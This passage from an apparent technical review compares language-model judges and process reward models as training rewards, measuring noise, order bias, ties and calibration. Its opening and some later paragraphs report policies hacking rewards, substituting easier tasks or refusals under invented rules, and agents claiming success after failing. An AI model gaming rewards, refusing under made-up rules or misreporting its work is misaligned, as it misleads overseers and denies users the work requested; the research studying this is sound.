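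There is stronger evidence that a judge's reasoning changes the form of the hacking. Policies trained on frozen PRMs wrote greetings, fragments and repetitions, which any reader would notice. Policies trained on judges learned to replace the task with one they would do well on, such as an easy exercise or a refusal required by an invented rule. The judge's written analysis can then be accurate about the substitute but irrelevant to the original request, and more reasoning doesn't correct this if it starts from the wrong task. But exploits that depend on counting steps are much the same for judges and PRMs.

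This form of hacking is also harder to detect with another judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, evaluated trained policies with a panel of three frontier models from different families. Stronger training judges greatly reduced the number of criteria that the policy was wrongly credited with meeting, but did not eliminate the problem. When the criteria omitted important kinds of failure, even strong judges using the criteria preferred the trained policy, while judges working without the criteria preferred the policy before training. The missing boxes in Ghimire and colleagues' experiment are a small example of such an omission.

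All the maths runs that stayed stable combined the judge with an answer check, a strict format rule or a second reward. When answers are known, applying the judge only to correct solutions, as PAPO does, has the best support because it was tested on several policies and in long runs. Without known answers, the format rule in *ScalePRM* worked for maths, but it stops only the exploits that its designers had already seen.

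## Measurements of noise in judges' scores

A judge's scores can be unreliable even when the policy isn't exploiting them. A judge may give different verdicts on the same text, favour whichever option comes first, return output that a program can't read, or give most of a group the same score. The effect on training depends largely on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward checkers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Suppose a judge accepts wrong solutions with probability $\rho^{+}$ and rejects right ones with probability $\rho^{-}$, both at random. The gap in average reward between right and wrong solutions then shrinks from 1 to

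$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}.$$

One language-model judge in the review had error rates of 33.6% and 16.2% on MATH-500, which gives $J = 0.50$. If all its errors were random, the policy would still learn in the right direction, but from a signal half as strong as an error-free judge would give.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested random errors by corrupting the test results used to reward a code-writing policy. Gupta and Joshi report that the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the run without noise when up to 15% of whole groups were corrupted, but corrupting 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that flipping every reward in a group of equal rewards still produces no update, while flipping just one reward produces a large advantage. A judge's unstable verdicts affect individual rollouts, so the larger drop is more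 relevant to judges.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that random flips are a poor model of real checkers' errors, which recur. In one experiment in the review, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker always accepted answers containing the word "python". The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, so randomness can give some protection, but only if it makes the flaw itself unreliable.

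### Different verdicts on the same text

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, was zero. Two runs still disagreed on 6.4% of the pairs on average. All the disagreement was on ten pairs of answers, where any two runs differed about a third of the time.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of outcomes changed on an identical rerun. It compared two models chosen because their published result was close to even, so many of the comparisons were probably hard to judge. The overall result moved by 0.5 to 1.2 points, because most of the changes cancelled out. Reinforcement learning uses the individual verdicts, which are less stable than the overall result.

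Judges give more consistent verdicts when the question is clearer. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 runs eight times on whether the agent had admitted that its work was incomplete. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. In *Loupe* (2026), a judge scored steps of a video-generation agent three times each, and the three scores were within 0.1 of each other for 93.6% of steps. Open models may be less consistent. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) found them much less stable than proprietary models when it sampled verdicts repeatedly, and most of the training runs described so far used open judges.

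Even a low rate of inconsistent verdicts can affect many groups. If each verdict has a 2.3% chance of differing from the judge's usual one, the chance that at least one verdict differs in a group of eight equally bad solutions is $1 - 0.977^8$, or 17%. GRPO's normalization then turns that verdict into a large advantage. In practice, the noise would be concentrated in groups of borderline solutions.

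Voting over several verdicts reduces only random error. Suppose a judge accepts a borderline solution 70% of the time. A majority of three verdicts accepts it 78% of the time, so voting raises accuracy if the solution is right and lowers it if the solution is wrong. The measured gains fit this. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that a majority of three runs agreed with people more often than the average single run did. *StepWiser* (2025) found consistent but modest gains from voting on steps, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found diminishing returns from extra votes. In *ConsistRM* (2026), voting with an untrained judge gave unstable gains.

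Turning sampling off lowered accuracy in *Rating Roulette*, although it seems to take less compute than other remedies for noise. It makes a judge's output more repeatable without making it more correct, so an error that appeared in only some runs may appear in every run.

A panel of different judges can also cancel systematic errors that the judges don't share, but judges often share them. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges together carry about as much information as two independent votes. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on recordings of agents using computers and found that they share a tendency to accept runs in which the agent claims success but has failed. On a set of hard cases, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%.

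### Order, prompts and unreadable output

Judges that compare two solutions often favour one because of its position. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) asked models to pick the correct one of two formal proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialized in writing proofs, fell from 94.9% to 9.8%. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), reversing the order changed one 7-billion-parameter judge's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 75.8 to 29.6.

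*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) measured how a judge's bias toward the first image affects training. It used GRPO to train an image generator on rewards from pairwise comparisons. When the judge saw each pair in one order only, the first image won 62.5% of the time, and the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first rollout in a group to 0.376 for the last. A rollout's place in the group is unrelated to its content, so the policy can't exploit the bias, and the judge's systematic error acts as random noise in the reward. Over 16 runs, training with one order finished 3.84 points behind training with both orders. When the same kind of judge was used only to choose the best of eight images, the loss was 16.4 points, because the bias directly selects early images.

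Judging each pair in both orders removes the systematic preference for a position, and the second call also averages out some random error. Shuffling the order takes less compute, but it only turns the systematic error into random error. Training can reduce the bias itself. *ConsistRM* raised judges' consistency between the two orders by 1.4 to 5.3 points. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a judge that had favoured the second response came to choose each position about equally often during its own reinforcement learning.

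Order can affect scores even when the judge scores solutions one at a time, because its instructions have an order too. When *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) changed only the order within the judge's rubric (its written scoring guide), the top-ranked candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging scores over several orders reduces this systematic error but leaves the judge's other biases in place.

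Unreadable output can be very rare. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a judge made 486,620 grading calls, and at least 99.99% of its replies had the required format. Failures are more common in other setups. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) traces failures to malformed output, endless repetition and refusals. One large Qwen model was almost perfectly reliable in most settings but often failed when it had to reason step by step in Greek.

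How the software handles a failed reply may matter more than how often replies fail. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic system for improving judge prompts, which accidentally deleted the scoring rubric. The judge's replies became unreadable, and the software silently replaced each one with a score of 3. These scores happened to be closer to the human scores than the original judge's were, so the system picked the broken prompt as the best one. In reinforcement learning, such a default score would reward whatever causes the failure if the other solutions in the group score lower. Asking the judge again corrects random failures, but not those that a feature of the solution triggers every time.

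### Coarse scales and ties

A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still give the policy little to learn from if it gives many solutions the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of these ties. The tie rate is the share of pairs within a group that have equal rewards, averaged over groups. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all rewards are equal, so GRPO makes no update from them.

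Their example is a group of eight solutions in which six have a reward of 0.8, the seventh has 0.6 and the eighth has 0. The six equal solutions account for 15 of the group's 28 pairs, so the tie rate is 53.6%. GRPO gives each of the six an advantage of +0.47, the seventh −0.28 and the eighth −2.56, so the policy learns mostly to avoid the worst solution. With a single yes-or-no verdict per solution, at least 12 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the minimum occurs when the verdicts split the group evenly.

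The experiments used medical and scientific questions without a single checkable answer. Each question had its own list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that the judge considered met. In the standard setup, the judge received one criterion per call, wrote an explanation and then answered true or false. The team varied each of these choices. Putting all the criteria into one call greatly increased ties with the smaller judge on the science questions:

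| Policy | Judge | Tie rate: one criterion per call | Tie rate: all in one call | Uniformity rate: one per call | Uniformity rate: all in one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5% | 57.0% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 26.3% | 63.6% | 2.6% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 32.8% | 32.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 28.9% | 35.9% | 4.3% | 7.6% |

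The single call also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria early in the list, so its scores had a systematic error as well as the ties.

A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies. With two policies and four test sets, each change to the standard setup has eight comparisons per judge. The table counts those in which the change produced the better policy:

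| Change | Qwen2.5-3B as judge | GPT-OSS-20B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Explanation after the verdict | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8, with 2 ties |
| No explanation | 4 of 8, with 1 tie | 4 of 8 |
| All criteria in one call | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Many of the differences are below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the size of the variation between repeated runs. Moving the explanation after the verdict produced the largest gains with the weaker judge, for example from 0.302 to 0.346 on one science test. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken explanation and then follow it. Text written after a verdict can't change that verdict, so any advantage over giving no explanation must come from the different instructions or from chance.

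The finer scale reduced ties in all eight measured settings but did not consistently make the verdicts more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B, it lowered measured accuracy in all four settings while producing better policies in most comparisons. The two accuracy figures aren't quite comparable, because a score of 7 instead of 8 counts as 90% correct, while a wrong true-or-false verdict counts as zero. The same rule inflates the finer scale's measured repeatability. A finer scale removes rounding, which is separate from random or systematic error, and it is useful only if the judge can tell a 7 from an 8.

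Reasoning in writing before scoring evidently doesn't always make a judge more consistent. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiments, verdicts were most repeatable when judges gave no explanation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that verdicts became less consistent without an explanation, though on different tasks.

### Reading a probability instead of sampling a verdict

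If a judge would call a solution correct in 70% of samples, a single sampled verdict is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. A program can read the probability of 0.7 directly from the model, which removes this sampling noise without collecting many verdicts and voting. The version of *Generative Verifiers* that writes no reasoning did this with the probability of the word "Yes". The probability may still be systematically too high or too low. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the solutions that receive 0.7 are correct.

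Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a policy on such a probability. Their scorer is a 26-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer that returns a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. It writes no text, so in form it is closer to a PRM than to a generative judge, but its task comes from a written question. For each solution, they asked whether the final answer was correct, with the two options in both orders, and averaged the results. They then corrected the average $p$ with two constants:

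$$r = \sigma\big(a \cdot \operatorname{logit}(p) + b\big), \qquad a = 1.036,\; b = -0.556,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and logit is its inverse. If the two orders give 0.76 and 0.64, the average is 0.70 and the reward is 0.58. They fitted the constants on 1,024 labelled solutions by other models and kept them fixed throughout training.

Reading the probability removes random sampling error, averaging the orders reduces a systematic bias, and the two constants correct systematic over- or underconfidence. The constants can't correct a wrong ranking, because the formula preserves the order of the scores.

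The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on MATH problems for 100 steps. Some Qwen models improve at maths even when the rewards are random, so one run used coin flips as a floor. Another used the answer check as a ceiling. A third read probabilities from the scorer's base model without the added layer, with the same corrections:

| Reward | MATH-500 | Calibration error on the policy's solutions |
|---|---|---|
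| None (before training) | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Base model's probability | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Added layer's probability | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer check | 76.9% | – |

The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of correct answers, after grouping solutions by score. The team measured it on all 25,600 solutions the policy generated during each run, one of the few direct measurements of a scorer on a changing policy. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, with no sign of reward hacking. But each run was far shorter than the one in which Tan and colleagues' policy learned to exploit its judge.

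The probability-based reward clearly beat the random one and matched the answer check within an uncertainty of about ±1.7 points. Its lead over the worse-calibrated scorer was 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, and each reward had only one run. The experiment supports using a strong model's probability as a reward, but it doesn't establish that better calibration trains a better policy. The difference was small partly because 57% of groups were entirely right or entirely wrong, and neither scorer could add much in those groups.

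The scorer's calibration did not carry over to harder problems. On 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, the average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. On these problems, the team also asked the scorer which step contained the first error and used the expected share of steps before it as a reward. If the scorer assigns a 90% probability to the first error being in step 3 of 4 and a 10% probability to there being no error, that share is $0.1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{4} = 0.55$.

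A check with new rollouts suggests that the flagged steps contained real errors. The policy reached the right answer in 13.3% of attempts that restarted just before the flagged step, and in 6.9% of those that restarted just after it. For a random step, the two rates were almost equal. Training on the hard problems without the answer check reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for the answer check alone and 75.7% for the answer check plus step credit. No two of these results differ reliably. A policy could raise its step credit by adding trivial steps before an error, but in these 50-step runs longer solutions tended to get less credit.

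### A reference solution for the judge

*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) shows the judge a written solution to the same problem and asks it to rate from 1 to 5 how far the policy's reasoning advances towards that solution. The policy never sees the solution.

The same rollouts were scored with the right reference, with no reference, and with a reference from another problem, to measure how much the reference contributes. The error rate below is the average of the share of wrong solutions that scored above 3 and the share of right solutions that scored below 4. Guessing would give about 50%.

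| Judge | Right reference | No reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.6% | 48.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.8% | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.8% | 36.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.2% | 38.5% | 50.2% |

On maths problems, the right reference halved the error rate of judges above a minimum size, and using a larger judge made almost no difference. On coding problems, the reference had no benefit, perhaps because a correct program can look quite different from the reference. Much of the reduction in error on maths is probably in systematic error, since a judge that doesn't know how to solve a problem will tend to repeat its mistakes. The team did not repeat the verdicts to separate systematic error from random error.

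For step rewards, the judge scores each partial solution, and step $t$ receives the change in score, $s_t - s_{t-1}$. If the judge overrates every partial solution by the same amount, the error cancels, but random error grows because the difference between two independently noisy scores has twice the variance of one. Xiang and colleagues compared the judge's scores with the success rates of 32 continuations and found that scores for partial solutions were noisier than those for complete ones, even before taking differences.

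The first step has no earlier score, so it receives $s_1 - s_T$, where $s_T$ is the score of the whole solution. Scores of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 give advantages of −0.75, +0.25, 0 and +0.5. The advantages always sum to zero, and a higher $s_T$ lowers the first step's advantage. A single-step solution gets an advantage of zero. After training, many solutions had only one marked step or none, which the team attributes to a penalty on overlong solutions.

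They first used these rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on problems it had failed to solve in 64 attempts, and then trained it further with answer checks. On AIME 2026, the policy reached 63.4% with step rewards, 61.7% with one judge score per solution, and 58.8% with answer checks in both stages. On the three other benchmarks, the single score did better than the step rewards. Training first with the reference-based judge helped, but scoring each step was not consistently better than scoring the whole solution.

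### A checklist for each kind of step

When agents use tools, a judge may approve a trajectory because its answer is right, even though the agent misread a tool's output, or mark down a sound plan for a harmless syntax error. *SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) attributes such inconsistency to vague criteria. Its method groups similar subgoals from earlier trajectories into several hundred skills and writes a checklist for each. During training, a small model matches each subgoal to a skill, and GPT-5-mini scores it from 0 to 3 against that skill's checklist. In one example, the checklist specifies a score of 2 for a solution that correctly derives $c < 44.75$ but doesn't state that a whole number $c$ can be at most 44.

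The checklist should reduce random error because it leaves less to interpretation. It should also reduce the systematic error of judging a step by the final answer. A further correction works against this second effect by adjusting the scores for each kind of subgoal to match how often tasks with that score succeeded, so the reward reflects correctness less and likely success more.

Jiang and Ferraro had the judge score 20 fixed subgoals from maths and 20 from tool use five times each during training, and the scores varied for only two of the 40. They did not repeat this test without the checklists, so it does not show whether the checklists made the judge stable. The training results are indirect evidence that they did. Qwen3-4B reached 95.8% on MATH-500 with the checklists, compared with 92.3% with a plain step judge and 89.1% before training. On BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, the corresponding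 scores were 51.3, 44.6 and 33.0.

The gain also depended on the weight given to the judge's scores. In the results above, that weight was 0.3, and the final answer had a weight of 0.7. With the judge's weight at 0.1 or 0.5, the method did no better than the plain step judge on MATH-500 and did worse on BFCL. With the judge's weight at 0.7, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 82.7%, below its level before training.

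## Direct comparisons in the same training setup

Results from separate papers can't settle whether a PRM or a generative judge is the better reward, because the papers differ in much more than the scorer. A fair comparison would change only the scorer and hold seven things fixed:

1. the policy
2. the problems
3. the scorer's size and base model
4. the source of its labels
5. the way of assigning credit to steps
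6. the computing budget
7. the length of the run

In the experiments with frozen PRMs, the credit assignment method and the source of the labels each determined whether a run stayed stable or collapsed.

Four studies come closest to a fair comparison. *StepWiser* compares PRMs and judges trained on the same step labels. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) use both kinds of scorer as rewards in GRPO, but only for whole responses. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of scorer in 14 fields without training a policy.

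| Condition | *StepWiser* | Wang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and problems | same | same | same | same |
| Scorer's size and base | same | same | same in one pair only | same |
| Labels | same | same preferences, but the judge also gets written explanations | different | same, but filtered for the judges |
| Credit | no step rewards; the scorer selects data | whole response | whole response | none; the scorer selects answers |
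| Computing budget | not matched | matched only among judges | not matched | not matched |
| Length of run | no reinforcement learning of the policy | best checkpoint of each run | step 800 in every run | no training of the policy |

None of these studies directly compares a PRM with a generative judge for rewarding the steps of the same policy during reinforcement learning. In the *ScalePRM* runs, a judge that explained its marks trained a better policy than one that did not, but these runs also used only the final verdict as the reward.

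### The same step labels, with and without written reasoning

A step in *StepWiser* is a chunk of reasoning with a single purpose, such as setting up an equation. Splitting at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it. *StepWiser* therefore used Llama-3.1-70B to divide correct solutions into chunks, kept the divisions that reproduced the text exactly, and fine-tuned the policy to mark chunks as it wrote. Solutions by the 7-billion-parameter policy then averaged 6.8 chunks instead of 9.9 steps, with unchanged accuracy on MATH-500.

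To label a chunk, the team had the policy finish the solution 16 times from that point and counted the right answers. They tried three rules for turning this success rate into a label. The first and simplest is the hard label from *Math-Shepherd*. The second requires the success rate after the chunk, divided by the rate before it, to exceed a threshold, which was 0.7 for the larger model. A chunk that lowers the rate from 60% to 30% passes the first rule but fails the second. The third rule adds a bonus for progress to the success rate, with progress measured by the change in the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds.

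The judge sees the problem, the earlier chunks and one new chunk. Like a PRM, it doesn't see later chunks. It writes an analysis and a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 in GRPO if the verdict matches the label. The judge is prompted to say whether the chunk contains errors, but the labels reflect the chance of success, so training has to teach it to judge that instead.

The headline comparison on ProcessBench, with labels from the ratio rule, is between a 7-billion-parameter judge with an average F1 of 60.5 and a PRM with 35.7. But the judge learned by reinforcement learning and the PRM by imitating fixed labels. The team's ablations separate the two differences:

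| Model size and training | No written reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, fixed examples | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 36.2 |
| 7B, fixed examples | 35.7 | – |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 47.9 | 60.5 |

At 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning and written reasoning each account for about half of the gain. At 1.5 billion, nearly all of the gain comes from reinforcement learning, and written reasoning made the judge slightly worse when it learned from fixed examples. Any comparison between a PRM and a reasoning judge therefore also needs to train both the same way. Raychev and colleagues' answer-only and reasoning judges differed in both training method and whether they wrote out their reasoning.

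When the team stopped balancing the numbers of good and bad chunks in the training data, the 7-billion-parameter judge became too lenient and its F1 fell to 47.9. Using chunks instead of splitting at blank lines raised the smaller judge's F1 from 31.0 to 36.2 but hardly changed the PRM's (23.9 and 24.1), so how the reasoning is split into steps can favour one kind of scorer.

*StepWiser* describes the judge as useful for training policies, but the judge supplied no online rewards. It only selected training data. The policy wrote several solutions to each problem, the answer check removed the wrong ones, and the scorer picked the remaining solution with the highest average chunk score. The policy then learned to imitate the selected solutions. These are average accuracies on MATH-500 and 1,000 other held-out problems, again with labels from the ratio rule:

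| Selection of training data | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60.1% |
| Answer check only | 60.9% |
| Answer check, then PRM | 61.9% |
| Answer check, then judge | 62.9% |

The judge led by 25 points in F1, but the policy trained with it led by only one point. With 1,500 test problems, a difference that small could be chance, although the judge also led by 0.7 and 1.3 points with the other two kinds of label. The answer check had already removed the worst candidates, so the scorers had less to contribute. The policy also never wrote new solutions in response to the judge's scores, so it could not learn the judge's weaknesses. *RightDiff* (2026) likewise compares sources of preferences, including scalar reward models and GPT-4o, by training a policy with DPO instead of online reinforcement learning.

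The team also used the scorers to guide a fixed policy, which rewrote a rejected chunk up to five times. Average accuracy rose from 57.4% to 61.3% with the PRM and to 63.3% with the judge. The judge rejected more text, about 295 tokens per solution compared with 220, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from giving the policy more attempts.

### Turning a judge's comparisons into rewards

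Wang and colleagues used both kinds of scorer as online rewards to train policies, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on open-ended requests. Both scorers learned from the same 40,500 human preferences. In some runs the policy reasoned before it responded, but the scorers received only the final response, so the results are indirect evidence about rewarding intermediate reasoning.

The first scorer is a scalar reward model, which returns one number for a whole response. The second is a judge that analyses two responses in writing and names the better one. The reward from such a judge is usually the probability that it prefers the rollout to a reference response. But the written analysis almost settles the verdict, so this probability tends to be close to 0 or 1 and is little smoother than the verdict itself. In a related test with a judge that rated one response at a time, 88% of the probabilities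 were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

The team replaced the probability with a count of wins, in two versions:

- **Self-competitive ranking** compares every pair of rollouts in a group, and each rollout's reward is proportional to its wins. Eight rollouts require 28 comparisons.
- **Anchor-guided ranking** compares each rollout with responses that a fixed reference policy wrote before training. With eight rollouts and eight of these anchors, it requires 64 comparisons.

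The two versions handle uniformly bad groups differently. In self-competitive ranking with a consistent judge, the eight rollouts always win 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 comparisons, so their advantages run from +1.53 to −1.53 in every group, leaving aside a separate format reward. This rules out the +2.65 advantage that a single mistaken yes-or-no verdict can produce, but eight equally bad rollouts still cause a full-sized update. With anchors, eight rollouts that lose every comparison get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them.

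The table gives the results with 8-billion-parameter scorers and a policy that reasoned before responding. AlpacaEval2 is the percentage of comparisons with GPT-4's responses that the policy won, according to a language-model judge:

| Reward | Training time | AlpacaEval2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 27.4% | 38.8% |
| Scalar reward model | 8.2 hours | 33.2% | 42.0% |
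| Judge, probability | 10.5 hours | 35.8% | 41.2% |
| Judge, self-competitive ranking | 13.2 hours | 38.7% | 46.4% |
| The same, with 8 votes per comparison | 15.2 hours | 40.0% | 47.4% |
| Judge, anchor-guided ranking | 10.6 hours | 39.4% | 47.8% |
| The same, with 8 votes per comparison | 11.8 hours | 41.3% | 48.6% |

With the usual probability reward, the judge took 28% longer than the scalar model and did somewhat better on AlpacaEval2 but slightly worse on MATH-500. Ranking brought a larger improvement on both benchmarks. The MATH-500 gain is more convincing because the answers are known, so a preference shared by the training judge and the evaluating judge can't explain it.

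Extra computation doesn't seem to be the main reason for the improvement from ranking on open-ended tasks. In a test with 3-billion-parameter scorers, the probability method used as many judge calls as ranking but reached at most 32.8% on AlpacaEval2, while the two ranking methods reached 36.4% and 35.8%. On MATH-500 the scores were much closer, at 45.2% for the probability method and 45.6% and 46.4% for the ranking methods.

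The comparison lacks a control in which a scalar model's scores are also turned into ranks, which would need no extra calls to the scorer. Without it, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the judge and how much from ranking.

Training time also depends on more than the number of comparisons. The paper presents anchors as a way to reduce judge calls, but with eight rollouts they do so only if there are three or fewer. With eight anchors, the judge made more than twice as many comparisons, yet the run finished 2.6 hours sooner.

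### A small scorer against a larger judge

Xie and colleagues kept more of the training setup fixed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. Every run used the same problems, settings and formula for combining the criteria, and the team compared the policies at step 800.

One kind of scorer was a probe, a small layer that reads the internal state of a frozen language model and returns the probability that a response meets a criterion. It resembles a PRM in form, but it scores criteria for a whole response instead of steps. The other scorer was a prompted Qwen3-8B judge, which generated a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion without written reasoning.

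The table compares each scorer's accuracy on fixed responses, the average reward it gave near the end of training, and GPT-4o's score for the resulting policy on 100 new questions. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

| Scorer | F1 on fixed responses | Average reward at step 800 | GPT-4o's score for the policy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.643 (0.573–0.708) |
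| Probe, 8B | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.506 (0.432–0.575) |
| Judge, 8B | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.594 (0.523–0.662) |

The small probe did best, but its interval overlaps the judge's, and each scorer had only one run. At the same size of 8 billion parameters, the judge trained the better policy, although it was much less accurate on fixed responses. Again, accuracy before training did not predict which scorer would be more useful. (The probes used in training learned from fewer labels than those in the accuracy test, so the first column describes them only approximately.)

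Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probe failed because it gave almost every rollout the maximum reward. In the groups they examined, the rewards' average standard deviation was 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the small probe and 0.102 for the judge. After GRPO's normalization, the policy may have been learning mostly from noise.

Reward hacking could also explain these numbers, because the policy may have learned to exploit the larger probe, which would have driven its rewards to the maximum. One response from that policy repeated chat-format markers, and GPT-4o scored it 0. The team examined only 32 responses per scorer, all from step 800. Telling the two explanations apart would require rewards from earlier in the run.

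The comparison also favours the probes because they learned from GPT-4o's labels and GPT-4o graded the final policies, while the judge had no training for the task. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of responses, people strongly preferred the small probe's policy to the untrained one, but they did not compare it with the judge's policy.

Scoring took 25.0 hours of total computing time with the judge and 2.3 hours with the small probe. The lengths of the full runs differed less, at 11.2 and 8.9 hours, because many scoring calls ran in parallel and the rest of the training took the same time.

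### Scoring steps in 14 fields

Lee and colleagues separated two choices that most papers combine: whether a scorer generates text before scoring, and whether it is trained on final answers or step labels. They trained scorers with all four combinations on the same base models and used each scorer to choose among sampled solutions.

In maths, with the human labels from PRM800K, the PRM did better than the outcome reward model, and both judges did better than the scorers that return only a number. The judge trained on final answers was slightly ahead of the one trained on steps. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 fields such as law, health and physics, the PRM and the outcome reward model were about equal, the judge trained on final answers was the best overall, and the judge trained on steps was the worst.

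Lee and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to the length of the solutions. A solution fails if the scorer rejects any of its steps, so the risk of wrongly rejecting a sound solution grows with every step. If a scorer wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps, each independently, it passes 86% of sound five-step solutions but only 40% of sound 30-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove a more general version: if errors on different steps are not too strongly correlated, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the combined score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. On MMLU-Pro, both scorers trained on steps did get worse on long solutions.

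This problem comes from combining step scores into one verdict. When each step has its own reward, a false alarm still gives the policy a wrong signal, but it doesn't necessarily cause the whole solution to be judged wrong. The problem affects methods such as PURE more, because the lowest step score determines the return.

This test counts every solution with a right answer as correct, so it also penalizes scorers trained on steps when they reject a solution that contains a wrong step but reaches the right answer. Such solutions make up 15.3% of ProcessBench. Some, like the one to the mask problem, never correct the mistake, although the paper treats the whole group as cases where the model recovered from one.

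The judge trained on steps also had less training data, and that data was skewed towards short solutions. The team kept a written check for training only if its verdicts matched the step labels up to the first error, which checks of long solutions rarely did. This left 94,156 checks, compared with 171,780 for the judge trained on final answers. Fields where the data shifted more towards short solutions tended to show smaller gains (a correlation of −0.625 across the 14 fields). On MMLU-Pro, the step labels also came from a language model. The weak result, which relaxing the filter did not fix, therefore reflects how this judge was trained as well as the difficulty of judging steps.

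### Results by training stage

The only learning curves among these direct comparisons come from a study without a generative judge. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, trained a PRM for agents that is unrelated to Choudhury's method of the same name. It learns both how likely an action is to lead to success and how much progress the action makes. If $M_t$ is the PRM's score after action $t$ and $\hat Q_t$ is the target for that score, the loss is, up to constant factors,

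$$\big(M_t-\hat Q_t\big)^2+\beta\big[(M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\big]^2 .$$

The second term penalizes errors in the change between consecutive scores. The targets come from the trajectory's final result and the PRM's own estimates for later actions, so they don't require extra rollouts from every step.

Xi and colleagues used this PRM to train Qwen2.5-3B with PPO on BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a grid world, and TextCraft, where it makes items from Minecraft recipes. The baselines were an outcome reward model and a process value model, which learns to give each step the final reward of its trajectory. The training curves for the new PRM rose more steadily and ended higher than those for the baselines, which were unstable or rose more slowly. The paper doesn't give numerical final scores for these runs.

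The PRM can score every action, but these runs used only its score at the last step as the reward for the whole trajectory. The experiment therefore compares three ways of training a scorer that returns a number and doesn't test rewards for separate steps.

A search experiment on WebShop suggests why the new PRM may have been more stable. When the team widened the search from 4 candidates with 4 continuations each to 8 candidates with 8 continuations each, success fell from 59.0% to 54.5% with the process value model but rose from 72.5% to 76.0% with the new PRM. Wider search and further training both give a scorer more chances to pick a bad action that it overrates.

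The two studies that trained policies against both kinds of scorer each report results from only one point in training. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the one that did best on validation requests, which hides any later decline. Xie and colleagues reported step 800 for every scorer, so the policy trained on the larger probe may have been better earlier.

The stage of training at which two scorers are compared can change which one appears better. With the smallest policy, the supervised and unsupervised PRMs looked about equally useful until the runs with the supervised PRM collapsed.

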